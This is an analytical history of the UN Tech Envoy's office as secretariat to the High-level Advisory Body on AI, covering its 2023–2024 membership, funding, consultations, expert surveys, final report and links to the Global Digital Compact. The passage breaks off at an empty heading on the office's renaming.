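# The UN Tech Envoy's Office as Secretariat of the High-level Advisory Body on AI

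## The Tech Envoy's office and how it became the secretariat, 2020 to October 2023

The Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (OSET), or the Tech Envoy's office, advised United Nations leaders on digital technology from early 2021 to the end of 2024. From October 2023 to September 2024 it also housed the secretariat of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 people whom Secretary-General António Guterres asked for recommendations on the international governance of AI. The Advisory Body published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report on 19 September 2024, both titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. Three days later, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that provided for versions of two institutions the Advisory Body had proposed, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. OSET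 became a permanent office under a new name in January 2025.

A secretariat is the staff who organise a body's meetings, research, consultations and documents but do not take its decisions. (The UN's civil service as a whole is also called the Secretariat, with a capital S, and OSET belonged to it.) The body they serve may consist of governments or of individuals. Members of the Advisory Body spoke only for themselves, unlike delegates to the General Assembly, who speak for their states and whose resolutions are acts of those states. UN Geneva's *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024) records a press briefing at which Carme Artigas, one of the Advisory Body's two co-chairs and a former Spanish secretary of state for AI, said that she did not represent Spain and that it was up to Guterres whether to turn the recommendations into a formal proposal to member states. Most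 members also had demanding jobs elsewhere, which is one reason such a group needs staff. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists the chief technology officers of OpenAI and Sony, a minister from the United Arab Emirates and many professors.

### From the Roadmap to a Tech Envoy

The idea of an AI advisory body came out of an earlier advisory group, the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which Guterres convened in 2018. Amandeep Singh Gill, until then India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, ran the panel's secretariat as executive director until 2019, according to his official biography in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Leadership*. The panel's report, in the text carried by the Cyber Policy Portal, mentioned that the Secretary-General might appoint a technology envoy, the post Gill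 later held.

Guterres responded to the panel with a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, launched on 11 June 2020, which proposed both the envoy and the AI advisory body. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General launches Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* notes the plan to appoint an envoy in 2021. CADE's *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body* describes the plan for a multi-stakeholder group on AI, with seats for member states, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society. The United Nations' *Providing Global Steerage on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Roadmap's AI proposals, lists fairly modest aims, including building global capacity to develop and use AI and correcting the lack of representation in global discussions.

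States and UN agencies had no seats of their own on the body that met in 2023, although several government officials served in a personal capacity. Its main task had also changed, to setting out options for governing AI internationally, up to and including a new agency.

The United Nations' *Implementing the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2021) records that the UN set up OSET in early 2021. An undated ITU listing of UN activities on AI describes the office as coordinating the proposal for the advisory body, well before the body existed. In January 2022 Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an assistant secretary-general for policy coordination, was still running OSET as officer-in-charge, and civil society groups were writing to the UN about how it should choose an envoy, in a letter published as APC's *Civil Society Stakeholders' Position Paper* (2022). Guterres announced Gill's appointment on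 10 June 2022, almost exactly two years after the Roadmap. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *UN Secretary-General Appoints Professor Amandeep Singh Gill as his Envoy on Technology* (2022) reported that Gill came from I-DAIR, a Geneva research project on digital health and AI, and took the rank of under-secretary-general, which put him in the Secretary-General's senior leadership team.

### The call for experts and the choice of members

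In August 2023, the UN called for experts to serve on the advisory body. Before appointing the members, it published a web page, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, with plans for "up to 32 experts" and a request for contributions to the body's operations and to a secretariat in the Tech Envoy's office (OSET).

The best-supported count of nominations is more than 1,800, from 128 countries. Both numbers appear in a draft slide deck about the project, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity*, and in *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2025), the annual report of the Digital Cooperation Fund, which paid for much of the work. The annual report dates the call for nominations to September. Some accounts give over 2,000 nominations, which may have come from rounding up, a later tally, or confusion with the "2,000+" experts and stakeholders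 listed in the slide deck as consulted after the launch. The total included people who had nominated themselves, as Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a member from Senegal, told the Geneva briefing.

Formally, Guterres narrowed the 1,800 names to 39. The terms of reference have him selecting members from nominations by member states and from the public call. But on the eve of the launch, a senior UN official told journalists that the Tech Envoy's office had selected the group, with input from other UN organisations such as UNESCO, according to Henshall (2023), in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the secretariat's own project document, describes a selection process run jointly with the UN human rights office (OHCHR), to which UN Women was also invited. These accounts are compatible if OSET and its partners drew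 up the list and Guterres approved it. None of them gives the criteria for individual choices or the names on the shortlist. Still, the office helped choose the Advisory Body's members, which is a larger role than a secretariat usually has.

The Advisory Body was larger than planned, with 20 women and 19 men from 33 countries. It included senior people from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and journalists asked about conflicts of interest. According to Henshall's report, the official answered that impartiality would "come about organically" from putting different interests on the same table. This argument supports a balanced membership but doesn't address what a member should do when the group discusses rules for that member's employer. Guterres presented the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023, and it first met, online, the next day.

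### The terms of reference

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, reprints the body's short terms of reference in full. They provide for 38 members from governments, companies, civil society and academia, "as well as a member Secretary". They also provide for two co-chairs and an executive committee that includes every stakeholder group. The body could set up working groups, and the Secretary-General could extend its initial one-year term.

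The body had to produce two reports. The first, due by 31 December 2023, was to give a high-level analysis of options for international governance. The second, due by 31 August 2024, would draw on feedback to the first and "may provide detailed recommendations" on the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency for AI. The word "may" left the members free to recommend no agency. Other clauses encouraged caution by requiring the body to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect current UN structures and the prerogatives of countries, regions and industry.

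Only the last sentence of the terms of reference covers the secretariat. It was to be small, based in OSET, and run on extrabudgetary funding, meaning voluntary contributions from governments and other donors, outside the UN's regular budget. The terms don't specify how many staff it should have or who should write the reports.

### Gill's two positions

Gill, who headed the office that served the group, appears in the final report's alphabetical list of members, which shows roles within the group only for the co-chairs and rapporteurs. He is not labelled as the member Secretary in the lists, but he probably held that position. There were 39 names for 38 ordinary seats, and he is the only person on the UN's members page whose stated position was a UN post.

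His seat was therefore part of the design from the start. It fits awkwardly with the usual division between members who decide and staff who assist, since the man in charge of the staff could also deliberate as a member. Under the project document, he was to meet the project team monthly and chair a regular meeting of UN agency leaders. The document also requires OSET to clear all communications about the Advisory Body or its secretariat unless the partners agreed otherwise in writing. Gill signed it for OSET. By the time of the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), he chaired the fund's steering committee, which has authority over its allocations. The 2023 project document does not name the committee's chair, so it is unclear whether he already held that position when the fund approved the secretariat's first budget.

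### The staff and their work

The project document gives the fullest account of the staff's intended duties, which went well beyond logistics. Staff were to prepare balanced agendas and materials, facilitate the meetings and take minutes. They were also to carry out research, foresight exercises and "report drafting", write opinion pieces, key messages and speeches, run consultations, and keep the work connected to the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. The document's risk table includes the possibility that members would fail to agree in time on an important issue. In that case, OSET and the United Nations University (UNU) were to provide impartial analytical support for the "constructive framing of contentious dilemmas". The planners therefore expected staff to help shape how members saw a disagreement, at least when it threatened the schedule.

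OSET led the project team in partnership with UNU and the UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS), which handles logistics and procurement for other UN bodies. Team members were normally expected to spend some time each week in OSET's offices at UN headquarters.

The final report has annexes on members, consultations and surveys but none on staff, and its closing thanks to UN personnel name nobody. A partial roster has to come from other places:

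- Quintin Chou-Lambert, senior programme officer at OSET, was the office's focal point for the project. His profile in the World Economic Forum's *Quintin Chou-Lambert* mentions more than 12 years of work in commercial strategy and at the UN, on subjects including cyber security and technology policy. He is also a contact for the Digital Cooperation Fund's own secretariat in its 2025 and 2026 reports, so the same officer appears on both the project's side and the fund's.
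- Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a data scientist who headed a programme on anticipatory action and innovation at UNU's Centre for Policy Research, became research lead. According to the United Nations University's *Senior UNU-CPR Data Scientist Appointed Research Lead for New UN Advisory Body*, her job was to coordinate research support to the members, on risks as well as on opportunities and governance solutions.
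- Isabel de Sola worked for OSET in Geneva. She moderated the press briefing of August 2024, where Artigas referred to her as a colleague from the secretariat and told reporters to ask her for advance copies of the final report.
- Sabine Becker-Thierry, executive officer at UNU, and Niels Guenther, senior portfolio manager at UNOPS, were their organisations' focal points for the project.

Only Fournier-Tombs has a published description of her duties. The sources give a title and a contact role for Chou-Lambert, and one morning's press appearance for de Sola. No source here credits any of the five with writing a particular passage of either report. The list is surely incomplete, because the project also had money for consultants, whom the document does not name.

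### The donors

The final report acknowledges "financial and in-kind contributions" from 14 donors but doesn't give amounts. The Digital Cooperation Fund's accounts list amounts for ten of them (UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office, *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds*, 2025). UN organisations launched this pooled fund in October 2023 to raise money for joint digital projects.

| Donor thanked in the final report | Paid into the Digital Cooperation Fund by 31 December 2024 (US dollars) |
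|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1,081,081 |
| Germany | 753,086 |
| Saudi Arabia | 648,000 |
| Finland | 545,292 |
| Switzerland | 509,480 |
| United Arab Emirates | 500,000 |
| Omidyar Network Fund | 350,000 |
| Italy | 217,700 |
| Singapore | 110,000 |
| Czech Republic | 19,880 |
| European Union, Japan, United Kingdom, Organisation internationale de la Francophonie | none recorded |

The ten payments total about $4.7 million. This is not the cost of the Advisory Body, because the fund also paid for other projects, including one on safeguards for digital public infrastructure such as identity and payment systems. By the end of 2024 the fund had passed $2.8 million to UN organisations for all its projects, so it had spent at most that much on the Advisory Body. The four donors with no recorded payment may have given staff time, venues, or money through another channel, but the value of any such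 help is unknown.

The project document also provides for an advisory group of donors to the fund's AI work, which would meet quarterly to receive updates and offer "strategic and technical advice". It rates the reputational risk of taking money from sources at odds with UN values as very high, and relies on vetting unfamiliar donors to limit that risk. It sets no separate rule to keep donors' advice from influencing the content of the reports.

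The first budget, in November 2023, was only $357,581. Almost three quarters went to UNOPS to bring the members to New York for their first in-person meeting on 7 and 8 December. OSET's share was $93,317, with up to $63,317 earmarked for help with the interim report, including consultants to do research and "aid drafting". UNU supplied the research lead but received nothing from this budget.

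## The interim report, the consultations and the surveys, October 2023 to August 2024

The office began collecting evidence before the Advisory Body had any members. In August 2023 OSET asked for papers of about 2,000 words on the issues that most needed global governance, the efforts already under way, and possible models. Leong (2023) reposted the invitation from OSET's LinkedIn page on 20 August, in *Call for Papers on Global AI Governance from the UN*, and the call closed on 30 September. In one reply, *Our vision for global AI governance*, ECNL, a civil society group that works on civic freedoms, argued for human rights impact assessments and proper funding of civil society's participation.

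According to the UN's *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, a "planning committee" would read the papers, which would then serve as background for the body's members. The page does not name the committee. Guterres had not yet announced the members, so the organisers saw this first batch of evidence before the members did.

### Two months to an interim report

After their first online meeting on 27 October 2023, the members divided into five working groups, on opportunities, risks, interoperability (making different countries' rules work together), norms and values, and international institutions. The working groups met more than 40 times, according to the Advisory Body's slide deck. The interim report came out on 21 December, two weeks after the New York meeting.

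Several members described the work to journalists in Davos in January 2024, and the UN transcribed the exchange. James Manyika, a Google executive and the other co-chair, said that "by one count" the members had held 400 meetings in just over two months. This is hard to reconcile with the final report's figure of more than a hundred virtual discussions for the whole process, unless the 400 included informal calls between a few people.

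Manyika and Marietje Schaake, a member from Stanford University, also described the members' disagreements. Members from the global South tended to be optimistic about AI but worried about being left out. Some members wanted to concentrate on long-term risks and others on present ones, a dispute that Manyika said ended quickly. Members also disagreed about whether to propose an institution straight away. According to Schaake, some colleagues feared that nobody would care about a report without one. She thought it inappropriate to claim after six weeks to know how to govern AI globally, and her side won. Neither mentioned the staff in this account, although Omar Al Olama, the Emirati minister on the body, thanked Gill "and the whole team".

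The UN AI Advisory Body's *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) sets out five principles for governing AI: inclusion, the public interest, governance of data alongside AI, universal participation through networks of existing institutions, and a foundation in international law. It then lists seven functions that an international system should perform, rather than proposing a single institution. These include regular scientific assessment, common standards, shared access to data and computing power, emergency response and binding rules. A table estimates how long each function would take to set up, ranging from 6–12 months for scientific assessment to 36 months for enforcement.

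### The feedback

Anyone could comment until 31 March 2024, the deadline given in a UN (2023) press release. According to the notice reproduced in eTrade for all's *Interim Report*, submissions would be public and the secretariat might contact respondents for more information. The online form was in English only, and the notice included an apology that cited a lack of resources and time. Saad's (2024) *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* shows that responses had to fit the form's sections, such as "Opportunities and Enablers", which had a limit of 3,000 characters. The language restriction was a serious weakness in a consultation meant to reach people who had been left out.

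OSET also approached organisations directly. The OECD (2024), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, said at the start of its response that OSET, as the body's secretariat, had requested it. The deadline seems to have been flexible, since the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) dated its comments May 2024.

Responsible AI UK, a research network, made a substantial submission. Kiden, Stahl, Townsend and colleagues (2024) invited the network's partners to contribute and received 13 survey responses. Twenty people then joined a video call on 22 February 2024 and sorted their ideas on a shared whiteboard, after which volunteers drafted the sections. The resulting paper has 25 named authors. *Responsible AI Governance* largely agreed with the interim report but called for legally binding rules to supplement voluntary ones, more attention to AI's environmental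 impact, and alternatives to shared pools of public data, including cooperatives and trusts that manage data for their members.

Others objected to the report's direction. AlgorithmWatch's *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024) accused it of a false balance between risks and opportunities. The US government thought it premature to propose any new panel, fund or other mechanism. In comments published alongside the Advisory Body's text, it doubted that AI researchers agreed on enough to support a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It also asked for more transparency, including several chances for member states to review the underlying analysis, and wanted the final report to make clear that it was not recommending action in upcoming UN negotiations. The last request conflicted with the secretariat's task of linking the work to the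 Compact negotiations.

### Geneva, the consultations and Singapore

The second in-person meeting ran from 11 to 13 March 2024 in Geneva. The UN (2024) schedule for the first afternoon includes a session with the UN's disarmament research institute. Members also met the International Labour Organization and the World Health Organization that week. On the last day they held an open conversation at the Geneva Graduate Institute, advertised in the Geneva Internet Platform's *How to Govern AI?* (2024).

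At a press briefing recorded by UN Geneva (2024), Gill said the body had created a network of more than 120 outside experts to fill gaps in its members' knowledge. Before he arrived, the UN moderator told reporters that Gill was "currently chairing" the advisory group's meeting. Gill was not a co-chair, so the moderator may have misspoken, or Gill may have led a session as a member.

An annex to the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI lists 47 consultation engagements between 5 January and 29 May 2024. Staff or members briefed UN member states on 12 January, 25 March and 22 April, and met the Latin American and Caribbean group of states in May. Some entries are appearances at events organised by others, such as the World Economic Forum, a G7 meeting in Trento, the Russian Internet Governance Forum and an assembly in Riyadh.

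The annex names OSET in two entries, a visit to China from 9 to 12 April and one to Brussels and Paris on 25 and 26 April. The office probably also took part in a visit to Silicon Valley on 15 April, but that entry doesn't name it. The annex doesn't list the people the visitors met or what those people asked for.

The annex assigns fifteen engagements to Europe, two to Eastern Europe, seven to North America, three to Latin America and two to Africa. It classes another ten as "global", and some of the European events had wider participation, including a dialogue between the OECD and the African Union. Even so, the consultations leaned towards the regions that the Advisory Body considered already well represented in discussions of AI governance.

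The third and last in-person meeting took place in Singapore on 28 and 29 May. ITU's *AI Governance Day* records that Artigas and Gill reported from there to a conference in Geneva. Artigas listed six conclusions: scientific information for policymakers, regular dialogue, cooperation on standards, support for the global South, pooled resources, and a mechanism to coordinate it all. These are close to the recommendations the body published in September, so the members had settled the outline of the final report by the end of May.

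### The deep dives and the published totals

Between 29 March and 24 May, the Advisory Body also held "deep dives", sessions in which it consulted specialists on one subject. More than 500 experts took part. Peace and security had three sessions, and agriculture and standards had two each. The other subjects had one session apiece:

- education, children, gender and the future of work;
- intellectual property, data, and open-source AI and the direction of the technology;
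- health and the environment;
- faith communities, AI's impact on society, and the rule of law, human rights and democracy.

The interim report promised a deep dive on finance. The final list doesn't include one, but the consultations included an event on finance at the Wharton business school.

A UN (2024) press release of 19 September and the Advisory Body's slides, web page and final report give totals for this work that do not fully match.

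| | Final report, main text | Final report, annexes | Other figures from the UN or the co-chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep dives | 18 | 19 sessions on 15 subjects | 16 and 18 in the slides; "some 20" from Artigas in May |
| Consultations | more than 40 | 47 | more than 50 in the press release and on the web page; both 40+ and 50+ in the slides |
| Written submissions | more than 250 | no list | more than 250 |
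| People consulted | no total | no total | more than 1,000 from Artigas in May; more than 2,000 in September |

The best figure for the number of deep dives is 19, because it comes from a dated list. Neither 16 nor 18 matches an obvious way of grouping the sessions. Counting subjects gives 15, and merging the paired sessions held on one day gives 17. Eighteen sessions had taken place by 22 May, two days before the last one, so the official total may be a count that nobody updated.

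The annex lists 47 consultations, which fits the phrase "more than 40". A total above 50 would have to include events that the annex omits. The annex leaves out the meetings with UN agencies in Geneva and the conversation at the Graduate Institute, and adding them would bring the total to about 50.

Over 150 organisations and 100 individuals sent written submissions. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, put the number of submissions at "more than 50", which must be a slip, since the same sentence includes the figures of 150 organisations and 100 individuals. The slides separately mention more than 100 papers, probably the replies to OSET's 2023 call.

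The figure of 2,000 people is the least certain. The deep dives, written submissions, expert network and two surveys account for roughly 1,300, and audiences at the consultations could make up the rest. But these groups overlapped. For example, OSET invited deep-dive participants to answer its surveys, and no published calculation shows whether OSET counted them once or twice.

### The risk survey

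OSET ran the AI Risk Global Pulse Check from 13 to 25 May 2024, at the Advisory Body's request. It built the invitation list from its own networks and those of the Body's members, including people who had taken part in deep dives. While the survey was open, OSET added more experts through regional networks and referrals from people who had already replied, especially experts from regions with less of a voice in discussions of AI.

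The 348 respondents came from 68 countries. Half were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which also includes the United States, Canada and Australia. Americans made up 21% of all respondents. Of the rest, 67 respondents were from Africa, 63 from Asia and the Pacific, 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 13 from Eastern Europe. The sample included 191 men, 155 women and 2 non-binary people.

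Survey respondents rated their concern that harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" in the next 18 months. Of those who gave an opinion, 71% were concerned or very concerned, and 2% were not concerned at all. Half said their concern had grown in the previous three months. Most also expected technical change (74%) and adoption (89%) to accelerate.

OSET also asked about 14 kinds of harm. Damage to the reliability of information came first, with 78% concerned or very concerned, followed by states' use of AI in armed conflict (75%) and inequality from concentrated control of the technology (74%). The last two were unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, such as agents escaping human control, and unintended interactions among several systems. They were the only harms about which fewer than half of respondents were concerned or very concerned.

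Respondents' overall concern averaged 3.98 on a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). African respondents had the highest regional average, 4.26, and those from Asia and the Pacific had the lowest, 3.79. The Western group's average was 3.93. Respondents outside that group worried more about most of the specific harms, with especially large gaps on inaccurate information in critical fields and on unintended autonomous actions.

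Women were more concerned than men about all 14 harms, and the gap was largest for human rights violations, at 0.63 points. Technical expertise made much less difference. The 127 respondents with experience of training or developing AI averaged 3.95 for overall concern, and everyone else averaged 4.00.

### The opportunity survey

The second survey ran from 9 to 21 August 2024. OSET again sought respondents through its own and the members' networks, and also used those of ITU's AI for Good meeting and UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. OSET invited over 1,000 people and received 121 replies, a response rate of at most 12%. The respondents came from 38 countries, about 61% were men, and 48% were nationals of countries in the Western group.

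The questions covered only the possible benefits of AI. Respondents rated the effects they knew of so far, from 1 (no positive impact) to 5 (transformative positive impact), and then the effects they expected over the next three years. Only the 78 respondents who reported specific knowledge of poorer countries answered the questions about those countries.

Respondents gave scientific discovery an average of 3.31 and economic activity 3.00 for high-income and upper-middle-income countries, compared with 2.08 and 2.17 for poorer countries. They saw hardly any reduction in inequality in either group, and they expected the gap between richer and poorer countries to persist in science and the economy. These answers supported the Advisory Body's argument that the benefits of AI would not spread by themselves.

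### What the invitation lists allow one to infer

The 71% describes 348 people who were within reach of the UN's networks and chose to reply. It doesn't show that 71% of all AI experts were concerned, because OSET didn't know who the world's AI experts were or what chance each had of being invited. For the same reason, a conventional margin of error would be meaningless.

The direction of the bias is uncertain. People known to a UN technology office may care more than most experts about AI's social harms, and some respondents had just attended deep dives on subjects such as children or human rights. This might help explain why loss of control over AI systems ranked so low. Referrals are another source of bias, because people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. Since the survey drew partly on the deep dives, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between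 independent sources would be.

The final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI calls the respondents a "strong, balanced global sample". They were balanced by gender and between the Western group and everyone else, which helps with comparisons within the sample. The share of women was almost the same in the Western group as outside it, so gender makeup does not explain the regional differences. The gender gap also remains among respondents with expertise in training or developing AI, with women averaging 4.07 and men 3.89. But neither comparison removes the bias in who received an invitation and who replied, and 13 respondents are too few to support strong conclusions about Eastern Europe.

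The risk survey shows that specialists in many countries were seriously concerned, including in countries that had little part in earlier AI agreements. It closed three days before the Singapore meeting, in time for members to discuss the results. The opportunity survey is less likely to have influenced the recommendations. It opened more than two months after Artigas announced the six conclusions and closed ten days before the final report's original deadline. That left time to add its charts and examples but very little time to reconsider the proposals.

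## The final report, the Compact and the permanent office, 2024

### Writing the report

Drafting the final report took just under three months after the Singapore meeting. Slides from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI show drafting as a separate stage after the consultations. At the Geneva briefing of 27 August, recorded by UN Geneva, Artigas first promised journalists advance copies the following week, then gave the date as 13 September. The Advisory Body published the report on 19 September.

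Members may have given Guterres a version before the 31 August deadline, but Artigas's dates suggest that the text was still in production when the deadline passed. The delay probably did little harm, because world leaders were not due to meet in New York for the Summit of the Future, a UN conference on international cooperation, until 22 September. Artigas expected to present the report there with Guterres.

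It is much harder to establish who wrote the text. The members wrote that the report "has many authors", but they meant everyone who had contributed to the consultations. Besides the co-chairs, the annex names two co-rapporteurs, Schaake and Ian Bremmer. A rapporteur is normally the member responsible for a group's report, but the terms of reference do not mention the position.

Artigas gave the fullest account of the co-chairs' work. A reporter asked whether technology companies had too much influence on the body, and she replied that its many members from universities and civil society balanced them. She said a co-chair sometimes had to act as "the referee", which had not been easy. Ndiaye saw no problem with including companies in the group. Neither explained how a disputed paragraph reached its final wording.

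The staff's planned duties included drafting the report. They probably wrote much of the first draft, since the report runs to about 100 pages and most members had other jobs, but no member has described this publicly. In their closing thanks, the members credited UN agencies and Secretariat personnel with "discerning assessments of the capabilities and the limitations of the United Nations". Officials therefore advised the members on what the UN could do, the subject of the report's seventh recommendation.

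The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI called its final report a "majority consensus". In UN practice, consensus usually means that nobody objects strongly enough to block a text, so the phrase mixes two standards. According to a note at the front of the report, no member had to endorse every point, and the members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement". ("Unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous".) The report has no section for dissents and lists members who disagreed with a recommendation alongside the rest, so readers cannot tell how many opposed it.

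### Seven recommendations and no agency

The members recommended that the UN set up:

1. an international scientific panel on AI, made up of independent experts who would publish an annual report, quarterly digests and occasional reports on new risks;
2. a policy dialogue on AI governance, held twice a year among governments and other stakeholders;
3. an AI standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and technical standards and identify gaps;
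4. a capacity development network of training centres that would also share computing power and data;
5. a global fund for AI, to help countries that cannot obtain these resources in other ways;
6. a global AI data framework, with common principles and model agreements for the use of training data;
7. an AI office in the UN Secretariat, to support the other six.

The terms of reference had invited proposals for a new international agency, but the members decided against one. They had learned from their consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. They also found that member states had little interest in "an expensive new organization".

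The members also thought the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model for an AI agency, was an imperfect one. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear programmes and helps countries to use nuclear energy peacefully. Its work depends on specific materials, which states mostly control, and on weapons that are costly to build and difficult to hide. AI involves companies as well as states, and the members expected AI weapons to be inexpensive and easy to hide. They thought the international agencies for aviation and shipping were imperfect models too, because regulators can separate civilian aircraft and ships from military ones much more easily than they can separate civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI.

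The members left open the option of an agency. They suggested that governments might reconsider if developers were about to build systems that nobody could control or contain, if people deployed systems that could not be traced to anyone, or if there were signs of "superintelligence". In the meantime the scientific panel would keep watch. This is the weakest part of the argument, since the members also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. A panel can help governments notice a danger sooner, but they would still have to negotiate an agency afterwards, which can take years.

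### The proposed AI office

The office would report directly to the Secretary-General and deal only with civilian uses of AI. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI gave it three tasks: to support the new bodies, to keep in touch with companies, universities and civil society, and to advise the Secretary-General while coordinating the UN's work on AI. Some of its staff could come on secondment from UN organisations such as ITU and UNESCO.

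The members repeatedly described the office as "light" and "agile", but they listed many possible tasks for its first year. The office would help recruit the scientific panel and organise the dialogue, with safety frameworks and thresholds for unacceptable risk as an early topic. It would design the capacity network and the fund, and aim to finance initial projects within six months. It would also classify global risks, review AI policies around the world, report to member states every quarter and run a steering committee with other UN organisations.

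The main argument for such an office is coordination. Many UN entities deal with some aspect of AI, but none covers the whole subject. The members argued that one office could serve several new bodies more cheaply than several organisations could. Under the Secretary-General, the office would be connected to the whole UN system "without being tied to one part of it", and it could use existing funding and administrative procedures. The members also wanted something the UN could achieve within a year.

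These arguments are reasonable, but the chapter contains no cost estimate and does not compare the proposed office with an existing host such as ITU or UNESCO. Those two agencies already ran the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, the main forum for coordinating AI work among UN entities.

### OSET's interest in the proposal

The proposed office closely resembled OSET, whose staff were helping to prepare the report and whose head was a member of the group making the recommendation.

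OSET's funding was also insecure. The UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024) lists nine sources of voluntary contributions to the office between January 2021 and November 2024. The largest were the European Union, with $1.79 million, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, with $1.5 million. The listed amounts total $5.0 million, although the committee gives the total as $5.27 million. About $2.35 million came from the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the Organisation internationale de la Francophonie, the four donors with no recorded payments into the Digital Cooperation Fund. The committee does not specify how much of the nine sources' money supported the Advisory Body.

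At the end of November 2024, OSET had two vacancies and nine people, including Gill and three junior professional officers. A permanent office funded from the UN's regular budget would benefit them.

This was a conflict of interest, regardless of anyone's motives. The usual safeguards are to disclose the interest and keep the person concerned out of the decision, but the chapter on the AI office does not mention OSET, Gill's position or any recusal. The staff's advice on the UN's strengths and weaknesses also bore directly on whether to create a new office, use an existing agency or do nothing.

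There is much less evidence that the conflict changed the recommendation. Gill was one of 39 members, and many of the others had no stake in a UN office. A scientific panel and a regular dialogue need staff, so members who wanted those bodies had good reason to propose an office without prompting. The terms of reference also required members to respect current UN structures, which favoured a modest addition over a new agency. The recommendation did not guarantee OSET anything, because Guterres could have built the AI office around staff from other parts of the UN.

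Outside critics focused more on the concentration of work in one office than on Gill's two positions. Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) is the most detailed of these assessments. The organisation, which works on human rights and digital policy, had supported members of the Advisory Body throughout the process. It assumed that the new office would build on OSET and expected it to be in New York.

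Global Partners Digital feared that a single office would make it harder for civil society to influence UN decisions. Since the Tunis Agenda, a 2005 agreement on internet governance, many UN institutions and forums had shared responsibility for digital policy. Each forum had its faults, but together they gave outside groups many ways to take part, and a single office might be more closed. The organisation also accused the Advisory Body of abandoning the interim report's principle that "form follows function". It argued that the members should have decided which functions the UN needed to perform, and in what order, before proposing institutions to fill gaps.

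The criticism about functions is persuasive, because the final report does not set clear priorities among its seven proposals. The fear of a closed office was harder to judge in September 2024, since the proposed office would have had no power over other UN bodies and would have had to consult outside groups. *AI Governance Beyond 2025* (Goel, Nilkanth and Singh, 2025) also recommends coordinating the UN's AI work rather than centralising it. It is a student project based on three interviews, and it wrongly describes the Advisory Body as still active, so it adds little weight. The "light-touch" coordination it recommends is also close to what the Advisory Body claimed to be proposing.

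### What the Compact took up

Member states adopted the Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future, the summit's main agreement. Three of the Compact's paragraphs correspond to four of the Advisory Body's recommendations.

| Subject | Advisory Body | Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Experts in a personal capacity; annual, quarterly and occasional reports | Paragraph 56: a panel with balanced geographic representation, to assess impacts, risks and opportunities; no schedule for reports |
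| Dialogue | Twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings; voluntary sharing of serious AI incidents | Paragraph 56: a dialogue alongside existing UN meetings; no frequency and no mention of incidents |
| Fund | A global fund with independent governance | Paragraph 63: a request to Guterres for voluntary ways to finance AI training and resources, taking the fund proposal into account |
| Office | An AI office that reports to the Secretary-General | Paragraph 72: a request to Guterres to propose an office that incorporates OSET and helps to coordinate the UN system |

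The Compact kept the proposals for the panel and the dialogue most fully, although member states left the design of both to later negotiations, which ended in resolution 79/325. It reduced the proposed fund to a request for options. According to the slides from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, the Compact also encouraged standards organisations to work together and countries to cooperate on better data sets. These provisions fall well short of a standards exchange or a global data framework. The slides include no counterpart to the capacity development network.

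The Advisory Body had proposed an office for AI without naming a host. Paragraph 72 of the Compact was more favorable to OSET because it named OSET and did not limit the new office to AI. OSET's strongest claim to a permanent existence therefore came from the Compact, an agreement among governments.

The similarities do not prove that the final report shaped the Compact. The President of the General Assembly submitted the final draft of the Pact and its annexes on 20 September, one day after the Advisory Body published its report, which left diplomats almost no time to revise their text in response. But paragraph 63 of the Compact refers by name to the Advisory Body's recommendations on a global fund, so negotiators must have known about that proposal before the report was published. This fits Artigas's statement in August that the members had shared their recommendations with governments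 at briefings.

The origin of the panel and the dialogue is less certain. Diplomats negotiated the Compact through successive drafts during 2024. If the spring drafts already contained both institutions, the final report cannot have been their source. The interim report of December 2023, which had called for regular scientific assessment, and OSET's contacts with the negotiators would then be likelier sources. The negotiations may also have influenced the final report, with members of the advisory body recommending what they knew governments were ready to accept.

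Artigas told reporters that the Advisory Body "as the body itself" was not aware of what was happening in the Compact talks, but OSET, its secretariat, had the job of linking the two processes and so could carry ideas between them. OSET had also supported work on Guterres's policy brief on the Compact in May 2023, five months before the Advisory Body first met. The Advisory Body's slides give the body's own email address as the contact for questions about the Compact. None of this establishes that OSET wrote or proposed paragraphs 56, 63 or 72.

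One account of how negotiators understood paragraph 72 comes from UN officials, who told the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions that states had negotiated the Compact on the understanding that OSET's existing functions would continue. This is useful evidence, but it comes from the side that was requesting the funding.

### From OSET to ODET

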